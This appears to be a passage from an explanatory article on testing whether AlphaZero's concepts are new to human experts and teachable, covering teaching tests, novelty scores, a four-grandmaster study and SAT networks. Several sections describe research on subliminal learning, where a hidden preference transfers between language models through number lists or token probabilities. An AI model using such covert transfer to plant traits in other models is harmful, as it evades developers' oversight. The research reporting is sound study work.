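Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found in October 2026 that it isn't necessary. They trained versions of Pythia-160M to prefer a particular animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained students on the lists. Control students learned from numbers written by models without the preference. The researchers then counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did:

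| What the two Pythia models shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

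So the strict claim is wrong, but shared history still made a large difference in this experiment. In the OLMo models, sharing training data seemed to matter at least as much as sharing starting weights (median gains of 3.4 and 2.1 points, respectively). The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

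In a second experiment, which is more like the AlphaZero lesson, the student wrote ordinary text and learned the teaching model's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference passed between models with different histories about as well as between copies of the same model. In tests with more models, it transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Some of this transfer wasn't very hidden, because the probabilities included those of animal names. When Tang and colleagues used only the ten most likely tokens and left out the animal names, transfer fell sharply. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

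Researchers also disagree about which weights have to change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect depends on training a small adapter and disappears when all the weights can change. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M while training all the weights, so full training doesn't reliably prevent it.

### What this means for a chess student

Nobody seems to have looked for subliminal learning in a concept test like the one with AlphaZero, so we can only infer its role there.

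There are two reasons to suspect this. The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero's final network, so θ<sub>0</sub> can stand for the student's own weights. The student also learns from AlphaZero's full list of move probabilities, which contains much more information than its chosen move. The main reason for doubt is that the theorem covers a small change in weights, while AlphaZero trained for hundreds of thousands of steps after that checkpoint.

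If hidden transfer occurs, a student could improve on unseen prototypes even if the prototypes have nothing in common, because any lesson from AlphaZero makes the student more like AlphaZero. A grandmaster would gain nothing from this transfer because they don't share AlphaZero's weights.

The control lesson on random positions should remove much of the problem, since it comes from the same teaching model. But the two lessons may not move the student equally far. In the formula, the student's movement depends on *J*Δ, the difference between its outputs and the teaching model's. Schut and colleagues chose students that disagreed with AlphaZero on more than 80% of the prototypes. Such a student probably disagrees less often on random positions, so the concept lesson would make larger corrections and move the student further towards AlphaZero than the control lesson would.

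This might partly explain why the concept lesson also helped more on random positions. A fairer control would use random positions where the student's starting probabilities are as far from AlphaZero's as they are on the prototypes.

### Controls for hidden transfer

The most direct check would copy the experiment that used numbers. For a concept about attacking the king with a queen, the lesson could contain only endgames without queens. If the student then improved much more on the concept's prototypes than on other positions of similar difficulty, we'd suspect hidden transfer.

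Another option is to teach a student from a separate AlphaZero training run with different starting weights. If the concept lesson beats the control by about as much for this student as for the original one, shared weights probably don't explain the advantage. The new student would need its own starting test and control lesson, because it may have learned different things by step 16,000.

A separate run doesn't fully protect against this, since preferences passed easily between different language models when students saw all the probabilities. Showing the student only AlphaZero's chosen move would be safer, but the student would learn less from each position, so the lesson might have to be longer.

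Experimenters should also check that the runs are separate. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones. They had to train replacements for their comparison.

If the student is a language model, we could put the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. When Cloud and colleagues did this with the number lists, the student's preference for the animal did not increase. Improvement from examples in a prompt is therefore less likely to come from hidden transfer, but the student may also learn less from them.

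In the AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues also built a graph that connects new concepts to each other and to familiar ones, with stronger links between concepts that are closely related or often occur together. They checked the graph by teaching students one concept and testing them on others, using a lesson on random material as the benchmark. Learning a concept helped students more with related concepts than with unrelated ones.

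We'd expect that if the student learned something specific, because becoming more like AlphaZero in general should help with unrelated concepts too. But related concepts often occur in the same positions, so a student may do well on a related concept because its test positions resemble the ones used in teaching.

Hidden transfer can also be selective. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences for 30 colours transferred in clusters of similar traits. If concepts behave the same way, subliminal learning could help a chess student with related concepts more than unrelated ones. The related-concept check is good evidence against a uniform pull towards AlphaZero, but weaker evidence against hidden transfer in general.

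### Does the improvement last without help?

Help during the test can also make a network look as if it has learned something. *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied this in programs trained like AlphaZero to play Go and Gomoku, a game where players try to get five pieces in a row.

During self-play, some of the programs had a tactical aid, a set of fixed rules that steered the search towards urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent who was about to win. The network could learn from the aid only indirectly, through the moves the search preferred and the positions that resulted. Li and colleagues then tested the programs with the aid on and off.

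This is how often the programs found a necessary defensive move:

| Game | Trained and tested without the aid | Trained with the aid, tested without it | Trained and tested with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 13.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go | 0.6% | 33.8% | 99.6% |

Comparing only the first and last columns would greatly overstate how much the network learned. In Gomoku, they differ by 86.2 points, but only 12.5 of those points remain when the aid is off. A program trained without the aid also scored 100% in Gomoku as soon as the researchers switched the aid on.

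Even the middle column reflects both the network and an ordinary search, which the program still used. In Go, the network itself clearly changed, since its own probability for correct tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24.0%. In Gomoku, that probability rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%, but the search turned this into a much larger change in the moves played. The chess study avoided this problem by testing its students without search.

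Li and colleagues also tested six checkpoints from one Gomoku run with the aid turned off. At the start, the programs solved between 4 and 7 of 271 defensive problems. At the last checkpoint, the program trained with the aid solved 47, while the one trained without it solved none.

These problems used the same kinds of patterns as the training material. On 1,500 problems with unfamiliar patterns, the two programs solved 67 and 48, a difference small enough to be luck. With the aid on, each program solved 1,461 of them, so the problems weren't unusually hard to detect. The network had apparently learned to respond to certain arrangements of pieces without learning a general rule about blocking threats.

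A chess student could pass the teachability test in the same way. Schut and colleagues split the prototypes at random, so the unseen ones may closely resemble those in the lesson. A better split would put each group of similar positions, such as those with the same pawn structure, entirely in the lesson or entirely in the test. A student that still improved would be more likely to have learned an idea that applies widely.

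### Missing prerequisites

A lesson may fail because the student lacks simpler ideas that the concept depends on. Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, models a learner as a set of concepts it starts with and a set of rules for reaching others. Each rule has a list of prerequisites, *S*, and a concept, *c*, that becomes available once the learner knows everything in *S*. If the learner knows the set *K* and has the rules *E*, then one step of learning can take it at most to:

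$$\Phi(K) = K \cup \{c : (S, c) \in E \text{ for some } S \subseteq K\}$$

For example, one learner starts out knowing only counting. It can then learn addition, which lets it learn rectangular arrays, and addition and arrays together let it learn multiplication. This learner is three steps from multiplication, and it learns nothing from a multiplication lesson until it knows both addition and arrays.

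The model therefore predicts a threshold. The learner can reach multiplication if there is time for three steps, but not if there is time for only two, however good the teaching is. Learners may also need different routes. In Taşkesen's example, a second learner reaches arrays directly from counting and uses them to understand addition.

This theory makes all-or-nothing assumptions, but a neural network may partly learn a prerequisite or gain a little from a lesson it can't fully use. The theory still suggests a useful experiment. If an early student fails a lesson that later checkpoints pass, we could teach that student the suspected prerequisite and then repeat the lesson. If the student now succeeds, while one given an unrelated first lesson still fails, the missing prerequisite was probably the problem.

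### When the teaching model is far ahead

A student can also be too small to hold the concept. An AlphaZero checkpoint shouldn't have this problem, because it has the same architecture as the final network, which holds all the concepts being taught. But size matters when a large model teaches a small one. In the Qwen experiment with 29 worked solutions, capacity may be why only the largest model improved substantially, although that model probably also knew more beforehand.

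Tang and colleagues found something similar for preferences. Pythia-160M could pass its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Size isn't the only factor, because a student sometimes learned more from a different model than from a copy of itself with the preference added.

The student's stage of training matters too. In 33 sets of experiments on Pythia-160M models, late checkpoints passed almost none of their preference for bears to a student from step 2,000, yet a teacher from step 2,000 could pass a preference on to late students. The ability to acquire a preference from another model's probabilities seems to have developed between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Chess concepts are different from preferences, but a very early checkpoint may also be a poor chess student, even when the teaching is good.

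In the experiments with numbers, two factors described most of the variation between checkpoints:

$$\text{transfer}_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is how well checkpoint *i* teaches and *b*<sub>j</sub> is how well checkpoint *j* learns. With a correction for how close the checkpoints were in training, this explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia models.

A similar grid could help explain why a concept lesson failed. Suppose a student learns nothing from the final network. If it also learns nothing from other strong checkpoints, while later students succeed with the same lesson, the problem is probably the student. If every student fails with one teaching model but succeeds with others, that teaching model is probably at fault.

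### Problems with the lesson

Sometimes a lesson contains information that the training procedure doesn't get into the student. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) showed this with lists of numbers from a model instructed to love an animal. They searched for a written instruction that would make the original model likely to produce the same lists. In their main experiment, 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the right animal.

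Hu and colleagues could sometimes recover the animal even from lists from which a student had learned nothing. They then changed the student's training, either by adding extra tokens to its instructions or by training only its embedding matrix, which turns each token into numbers. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning, and some models that had shown none before acquired the preference. So before dropping a chess concept, it would be sensible to repeat the lesson with a different learning rate or with different layers allowed to change.

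Poor prototypes can also make a concept look less teachable than it is. Suppose only 40% of a concept's prototypes really require it, and the rest fit the concept vector by chance. A lesson might raise the student's agreement with AlphaZero by 50 points on the real prototypes and 5 points on the others, for an average gain of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 23 points. If a control lesson raised agreement by 10 points on both kinds, the measured teachability would be 13 points, compared with 40 on the real prototypes alone. To detect this, we could check whether the student improves most on the positions that score highest on the concept.

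A student may also fail because the lesson is too short. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred different texts, each used several times, transferred about 90% as much of a preference as 20,000 different texts did. A small set of prototypes may therefore be enough if the student trains on it for long enough.

But training for too long can make a student worse. In the experiments with numbers, longer training sometimes increased transfer but made the student worse at ordinary language. Similarly, a chess student that studies the same few positions for too long might get worse at chess in general and fail on unseen prototypes, even though it had started to learn the concept.

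Schut and colleagues plot students' scores after each epoch for several concepts. We'd want the same graph for every concept that fails. If the student's score is still rising when the lesson ends, the lesson was too short to justify rejecting the concept. If the score rises and then falls, the experimenter should end the lesson earlier. A separate set of prototypes should be used to choose when, so that the final test positions stay unseen.

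## How can a concept be shown to be new to human experts?

A concept can appear late in AlphaZero's training and pass the teaching test but already be in chess textbooks. To check whether the concepts they found were new to people, Schut and colleagues used a collection of grandmaster games and a test with four grandmasters.

They started with a numerical comparison because they think an expert's judgement of whether an idea is new is too subjective. Almost any complex plan resembles something familiar, such as a sacrifice for long-term gain. Describing the plan in words makes it sound even more familiar, because the words already stand for existing ideas.

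### Do AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack?

The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, this gave two tables of activations, with one row per position and one column per activation.

The rank of a table is the number of independent directions among its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) point the same way, so their rank is 1, and adding the row (0, 1) raises it to 2. Schut and colleagues treat rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts in the games:

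| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5% higher than human games in layer 19 and 3% higher in layer 23, so the researchers looked for new concepts in those two layers.

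This is weak evidence of new concepts. A rank is only a count of directions, so two sets of games could have the same rank without sharing any directions. The rank can also grow with the number of positions sampled. The researchers used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size wouldn't limit the rank. But a larger sample could still contain rare features that this one missed.

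AlphaZero's games might also just contain more varied positions. The researchers reject this explanation because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. But a neural network can turn two sets of inputs with equal rank into activations with different ranks. Suppose a layer copies two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has a third neuron that is active only when both are 1. The human games contain the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while AlphaZero's games also contain (1, 1). The input rank is 2 for both, but the layer's rank is 2 for the human games and 3 for AlphaZero's. The extra direction represents a combination that didn't come up in the human games but that any player might understand.

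### The novelty score

The ranks describe whole collections of games, so the researchers also needed a score for each concept. They found the main directions in the activations for each set of games, then tried to rebuild the concept vector **v** from each set of directions:

$$\text{Novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,\mathbf{u}^{\text{human}}_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\,\mathbf{u}^{\text{AZ}}_i \Big\rVert^2$$

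Each **u**<sub>i</sub> is one direction, *k* is the number of directions used, and β and γ are the amounts of each direction that give the best fit. The first term is the error left after rebuilding the concept from human games, and the second is the error when using AlphaZero's games. A positive score means the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games is more accurate.

Take an invented concept vector, (1, 2, 2). The first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for the human games, and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) for AlphaZero's:

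| Directions used | Error with human games | Error with AlphaZero's games | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The researchers used the same number of directions from each set, because otherwise the set with the higher rank would have an advantage. They tried various values of *k* and kept a concept only if its score was positive for all of them. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Together, the two filters kept less than 2% of the original candidates.

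The printed formula has a mistake. The directions come from a singular value decomposition, which splits a table of activations **Z** into three matrices:

$$\mathbf{Z} = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The preprint and the published version both call the directions columns of *U*, but they should be columns of *V*. In layer 19, the concept vector and each column of *V* have 16,384 entries, one per activation, while each column of *U* has 17,184, one per position. The researchers probably used *V*, since the calculation is impossible with *U*.

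A concept passes this filter if its margin is positive for every *k*, however small. A random direction would pass less than half the time, because for any single *k* it is equally likely to fit either set of games better. About 73% of the concepts passed, so the score probably reflects more than chance.

The concepts may pass the novelty test just because the researchers found them all in AlphaZero's own games. We'd expect their vectors to fit those games better than human games even if the ideas were familiar. A good control would be to find vectors for known ideas, such as king safety, in the same games and calculate their novelty scores. If most of these passed too, passing would be weak evidence that an idea is new to people.

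### Why the human games don't show what people know

The main objection to the novelty score is that both sets of directions come from AlphaZero. The "human" set describes how AlphaZero's network responds to positions that people reached, which isn't the same as what those people understood.

Using AlphaZero's network to process human games can make a new concept look familiar. Suppose a grandmaster misses a strong queen retreat and plays an ordinary attacking move instead. The network's activations for that position may still represent the retreat, so the idea becomes part of the human set although the grandmaster never thought of it.

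A familiar concept can also look new. If every strong player knows how to punish a certain mistake, they will rarely make it, so positions that call for the punishment will be rare in grandmaster games. The concept could then get a high novelty score even if textbooks already teach it.

The score compares two parts of M, what the machine knows, and doesn't measure H, what humans know. A more direct test would collect positions from grandmaster games where a concept applies and count how often the players found the move it leads to. We could then compare this with how often they found equally difficult moves based on well-known ideas. If they did much worse on the new concept, they probably weren't using it.

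Human knowledge also changes over time, partly because players have studied AlphaZero's games. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, give the example of AlphaZero's habit of pushing its h-pawn to h6 to restrict a castled king, which a 2019 book described. We should compare AlphaZero's play with human games from before its release to find out what it discovered, and with recent human games to find out what it can still teach people.

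### Do human concepts fade inside a strong network?

Another approach is to look for parts of a network where human concepts become hard to detect. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away).

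The researchers' best probes were about 80% to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorized openings don't help. Expert players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these positions. For example, the accuracy of one type of probe for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relies on memorized patterns.

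Neither result shows that the network has a concept people lack. The deeper layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information that earlier layers have already used. We'd expect this even in a network with only the concepts found in chess books.

Two of the three types of probe may also have missed information about knight outposts because they read only the activations for the move. The network represents a position and a possible move as 79 tokens, and the information could be in the other tokens. The third type read all the tokens, but it was only 57% to 67% accurate even on standard chess, so its failures are hard to interpret.

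The probes may also have contributed to the drop on Chess960, because they were trained on standard positions. Training probes only on Chess960 positions avoids this problem, but 40 examples per concept are very few for a probe with more than a thousand coefficients.

Human concepts don't always fade in the later layers of strong chess networks. In AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues' probes usually improved through the first ten or so layers and then levelled off, and Schut and colleagues still detected human concepts in layers 19 and 23.

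Even if human concepts disappeared from a layer, we wouldn't know what had replaced them. The layer might contain new concepts, familiar ones in a different form, or little more than the network's choice of move. To show that it contains a new concept, someone would have to find the concept and show that it is useful.

### Teaching four grandmasters

For their second test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play with McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four knew the program's style well.

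The grandmasters worked at home, in three phases:

1. They had two hours to solve a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each concept.
2. They had one hour to study AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, which were lines of moves.
3. They had two hours to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Three of the grandmasters worked on three concepts each, and the fourth worked on four. No two received the same set, because the researchers wanted to try as many concepts as possible. They randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after, and never told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together.

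A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster's answer matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The percentages for each grandmaster come from the preprint and the counts from the published version. The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, which is probably a misprint for 7 of 16. The same table lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, while 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9.

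All four grandmasters improved, but the gains are small in absolute terms. The fourth solved one more puzzle than before, and the first accounts for almost half of the total gain.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept (11/13). Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average about seven standard errors above zero.

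That standard error is too small for these results. Each concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles. The least spread-out set of changes that fits the totals is five gains of two, three gains of one, three unchanged scores and two losses of one. Even that set has a standard error of 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still reasonable evidence of an improvement, but much weaker than it would be if the published figure were correct.

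### Did the grandmasters improve because of the concepts?

The grandmasters were given different puzzles before and after the lesson, so the later ones may have been easier. The random split makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out. If the lesson had no effect and the grandmasters would have solved the same 37 of the 104 puzzles whenever they saw them, a random split would put at least 24 of those 37 in the final phase about 2% of the time.

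Other effects of the lesson are harder to rule out. The grandmasters, unlike the AI students in the teaching test, had no control lesson. They may have improved because they got used to the format or learned what kind of move the researchers were looking for. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might start to consider quiet retreats and strange sacrifices in every position.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming. They argue that players at this level are less susceptible because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. This is plausible, but even a world champion who normally considers such moves may reject them as too risky, and would learn from AlphaZero's solutions that the risky move is often right in these puzzles.

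With the same number of grandmasters, a better design could have each player also solve puzzles in the final phase that test concepts only the other players had studied. A player who improved just as much on those puzzles probably learned a general habit from the lesson, while one who improved mainly on the concepts they had studied probably learned something specific.

Like the test for AI students, this one measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player can fail by choosing a different but equally good move. A player can also choose AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts on each puzzle, so an independent expert could use these notes to judge whether each player had found the idea as well as the move.

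The scores before the lesson are also hard to interpret. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, either because they already had the idea or because they found the move in some other way. A player who narrowed each position down to four sensible moves and picked one at random would get about the same score.

The other three-quarters don't show that people in general lack the concepts. By design, AlphaZero's checkpoint from step 512,000 also failed all these puzzles when it played without search, although with search it was stronger than any human. So a player can miss AlphaZero's move and still understand chess extremely well.

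### A concept that one grandmaster seemed to learn

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in detail. A grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster plays a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then almost the same as after the grandmaster's move, but Black's pawn is on h6, where it leaves the king more exposed. In one continuation, this lets White give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less, and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

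In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2. One idea behind the move is to advance a pawn in front of White's king, which opens lines on that side of the board. Players usually avoid this because it exposes the king. The grandmaster said the queen move was useful but called the pawn advance "not natural".

The researchers acknowledge that the exact connection between these puzzles isn't clear. They describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of a piece, but this would fit a great deal of good chess. The network may group the positions by something quite specific that nobody has managed to describe. The grandmaster could also have improved by learning something general, such as to look for quiet moves that prepare a sacrifice.

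The improvement on this concept could easily be luck. If the grandmaster would have solved the same two of the eight puzzles without the lesson, a random split would put both after the lesson 21% of the time.

A stronger objection, from the Lichess post, is that grandmasters may know the ideas in these puzzles but miss the moves because they can't calculate as well as AlphaZero. Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king is a familiar idea. The bishop move to g5 is so strong because of a queen sacrifice several moves later, and a player who doesn't see that far has little reason to prefer the bishop move.

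To separate these explanations, we could show grandmasters the position just before White has to commit to the queen sacrifice, when far less calculation is needed. If they still rejected the sacrifice after plenty of time to think, they would probably be missing an idea about when a queen is worth giving up. If they found it easily, the original difficulty was mostly calculation.

The grandmasters' comments are useful evidence because people who know the game this well are good judges of what is unusual. They described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new", and one called a plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But these comments are about particular moves and plans, and an idea that is hard to spot isn't necessarily new. It would help to mix AlphaZero's puzzles with equally difficult ones based on known themes and ask grandmasters to rate how new each idea is, without telling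 them which puzzles came from AlphaZero.

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. Failures like this may be due more to the puzzles than to the concept or the player. For example, AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 was an arbitrary choice among drawing moves, so a grandmaster who studied it would have no good reason to copy it.

### Does an AI student's success predict a person's?

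The teaching test removed most candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw them. Filtering this way makes sense only if concepts that are easy for an AI student to learn tend to be easier for people too.

We can't tell from the chess study whether AI students' success in learning a concept predicts people's success. All 13 concepts taught to the grandmasters had passed the test with AI students, so we don't know how the grandmasters would have done on concepts that failed it. They didn't improve on five of the 13, so passing the test didn't guarantee that people would learn a concept. To measure the link, researchers would have to teach people some concepts that AI students had failed to learn, then compare the gains of people and AI students across many concepts.

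In *Model Human Learners* (2025), each simulated student received the same sequence of fraction problems as one real student. An AlphaZero checkpoint and a grandmaster could likewise study the same few puzzles. The lessons they received in the original study were much less alike.

Results from other fields are mixed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) proposes judging an explanation by how much it helps a human or machine student predict what the teacher will do. But *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that when researchers used this method on sentiment analysis and question answering, their results with AI students differed significantly from their results with people.

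*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) reports that people learning from machine teachers tended to be more accurate when the machine's internal representation was more closely aligned with theirs. The correlation was 0.86 in one experiment and 0.59 in another, but the reported significance levels imply that each was based on only about six data points, and the second could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, AI students probably make AlphaZero's concepts look easier to learn than they are for people, because an earlier checkpoint's representation of chess is much closer to the final version's than a grandmaster's is.

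AI students may be more useful for estimating how hard a puzzle is. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), language models simulated classes of up to 300 students answering test questions. The simulated scores correlated with real students' performance at between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and school grade. A similar method might help researchers choose equally difficult puzzles for before and after a lesson, though nobody has shown that it works for grandmasters.

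Press and Golubev compared a different automatic test with human judgement. They had language models write chess ideas as short computer programs, such as one that checks whether a player is ahead in material. They scored each idea by how well it separated good continuations from bad ones in positions the model had not seen. Fifteen titled players saw pairs of explanations and chose the one in each pair that better explained why a position was good.

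The players preferred the explanation with the higher score in 60.8% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.8% to 71.5%, so this could be chance. On questions where all the players agreed, the figure rose to 77.5%. But two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, and preferring an explanation is different from learning from it.

Most of these ideas were familiar, such as having more material or two bishops against one. But when an idea is written as a program instead of a concept vector, we can run it directly on any collection of human games. We could then see how often players reached positions where the idea applied and what they did next, without using AlphaZero's activations as a stand-in for human knowledge.

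### Has anyone repeated the grandmaster study?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication. The closest work may be a 2026 study by Cui and colleagues. According to Press and Golubev, it turned chess engines' lines of play into written plans and tested whether people and language models could use those plans against new replies.

A full replication would be difficult because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and Schut and colleagues withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy. But they released the puzzles from the experiment. Other researchers could give these to new players, add a control lesson and have several people study the same concept. This would provide much more evidence about each concept than the original experiment, in which only one grandmaster studied each set of puzzles.

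Professional Go games also provide evidence, on a much larger scale but with less control. Professionals have trained with superhuman programs for years, so we can see whether their play has changed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured their "strategic tension", which is high when the outcomes in different parts of the board depend strongly on one another.

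Tension in professional games peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and then stayed above its earlier level. This brought professionals' play closer to that of modern Go programs. The change doesn't seem to come from copying simple habits, because professionals did not adopt the tendency of some programs to play further from the previous move or closer to the edge.

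But the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that this was soon after an earlier generation of Go programs appeared, though other changes in professional training could also have contributed. Their measure of human play also relies on a machine's evaluation, as the novelty score in chess does, because it uses KataGo, an open-source Go program, to estimate how different parts of the board affect one another.

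This is good evidence that experts' play has moved towards that of machines, but it doesn't identify a concept they learned. Higher tension isn't a skill in itself, since beginners' games have more of it than strong players' games do. A more specific test would take one recognizable idea and check that professionals almost never used it before a program did. If they then adopted it soon after studying the program's games, and won more often in the positions where it applied, the program probably taught them something new.

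## Do the tests carry over to language models and other systems?

Researchers have used a version of the teaching test outside chess, on a network that solves logic puzzles. Language models are harder to test because they learn from human writing, their tasks often have many good answers, and few developers publish checkpoints.

### Teaching a smaller network to solve logic puzzles

Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is false". The solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. This is the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT.

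NeuroSAT is a neural network trained on millions of small random puzzles, each labeled only with whether it had a solution. The network keeps a list of 128 numbers for each clause and for each way of setting a variable ("x is true", "x is false"), and updates these lists over many rounds.

*Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looked for concepts in these numbers and found that two directions accounted for about 98% of the variation. The first showed whether NeuroSAT currently set a variable to true or false, and how much "support" the variable had.

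A variable supports a clause if it alone makes the clause true. If x, y and z are all true, x supports the clause above because the other two parts are false, so changing x would break the clause. A variable that supports no clauses can change without breaking any.

The researchers then built a simpler student with 91% fewer weights. It couldn't learn to solve puzzles from the usual labels, so they trained it to match NeuroSAT's internal numbers, after compressing each list from 128 numbers to 64. This worked, but not as well as they suggest. Their main text calls the student's accuracy identical to NeuroSAT's, while their appendix shows a clear gap on the harder random puzzles:

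| Clauses per variable | Solved by NeuroSAT | Solved by the student |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 16% |

The student did much better on puzzles that the researchers had built around a known solution, solving at least 96% of them.

The experiment shows that the student was large enough to hold much of what NeuroSAT had learned. It failed at first because it couldn't learn this from yes-or-no labels.

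This is weaker evidence about any single concept, because the lesson included everything in the compressed numbers and the experiment had no control lesson. Any detailed set of targets might have helped the student more than one yes-or-no label per puzzle. A good control would remove the information about support from the targets and check whether the student then did worse.

Shoham and colleagues also put the concept into ordinary code. WalkSAT, a classic method, repeatedly picks a clause that doesn't hold and changes one of its variables. Two-thirds of the time, the new version changes a variable with no support, and the rest of the time it changes one that supports a single clause. It reached a solution about 1.5 times as fast as the original. Hidden transfer through shared weights can't explain this improvement, because the program has no weights.

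But earlier human-designed methods already used support, and one version of WalkSAT changed variables with no support whenever it could. At most, NeuroSAT contributed a better rule for using a known idea. The published comparison covers only 40 puzzles of one size and difficulty.

### What changes with language models

Any human idea in AlphaZero's network came from playing chess, but a language model may have learned such an idea from its training text. Anyone claiming that a concept is new to the people who wrote that text would have to show that none of them had it. The concept could appear in different words, or in another language, anywhere in trillions of tokens.

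Learning a concept late in training is weaker evidence that the concept is new to people when the model is a language model than when it is AlphaZero. Late in its training, AlphaZero was already stronger than any human player, which gave some reason to think that its newest ideas were new to people. A language model may learn a concept late because the concept is rare in human writing. For example, an early checkpoint might lack a concept from medieval law only because it hasn't been trained on enough text about the subject.

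Many developers have a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. A test built around this stage would be the closest match to the chess study. The student would be the checkpoint from just before the stage, and the lessons would come from the finished model. Any idea the student lacked would then be more likely to come from the finished model's practice than from text the student hadn't been trained on. The developer would still have to check that the problems and their solutions didn't contain the idea.

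Scoring is also harder. In chess, we can count how often the student picks the same move as AlphaZero. Two language models can choose different words, such as "large" and "big", and mean the same thing. For a problem in mathematics or programming, we can ignore the wording and check whether the answer is correct. For an essay or a piece of advice, people or another model have to judge the answers, and they may not recognize a good answer that relies on an idea they lack.

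### Which models have public checkpoints?

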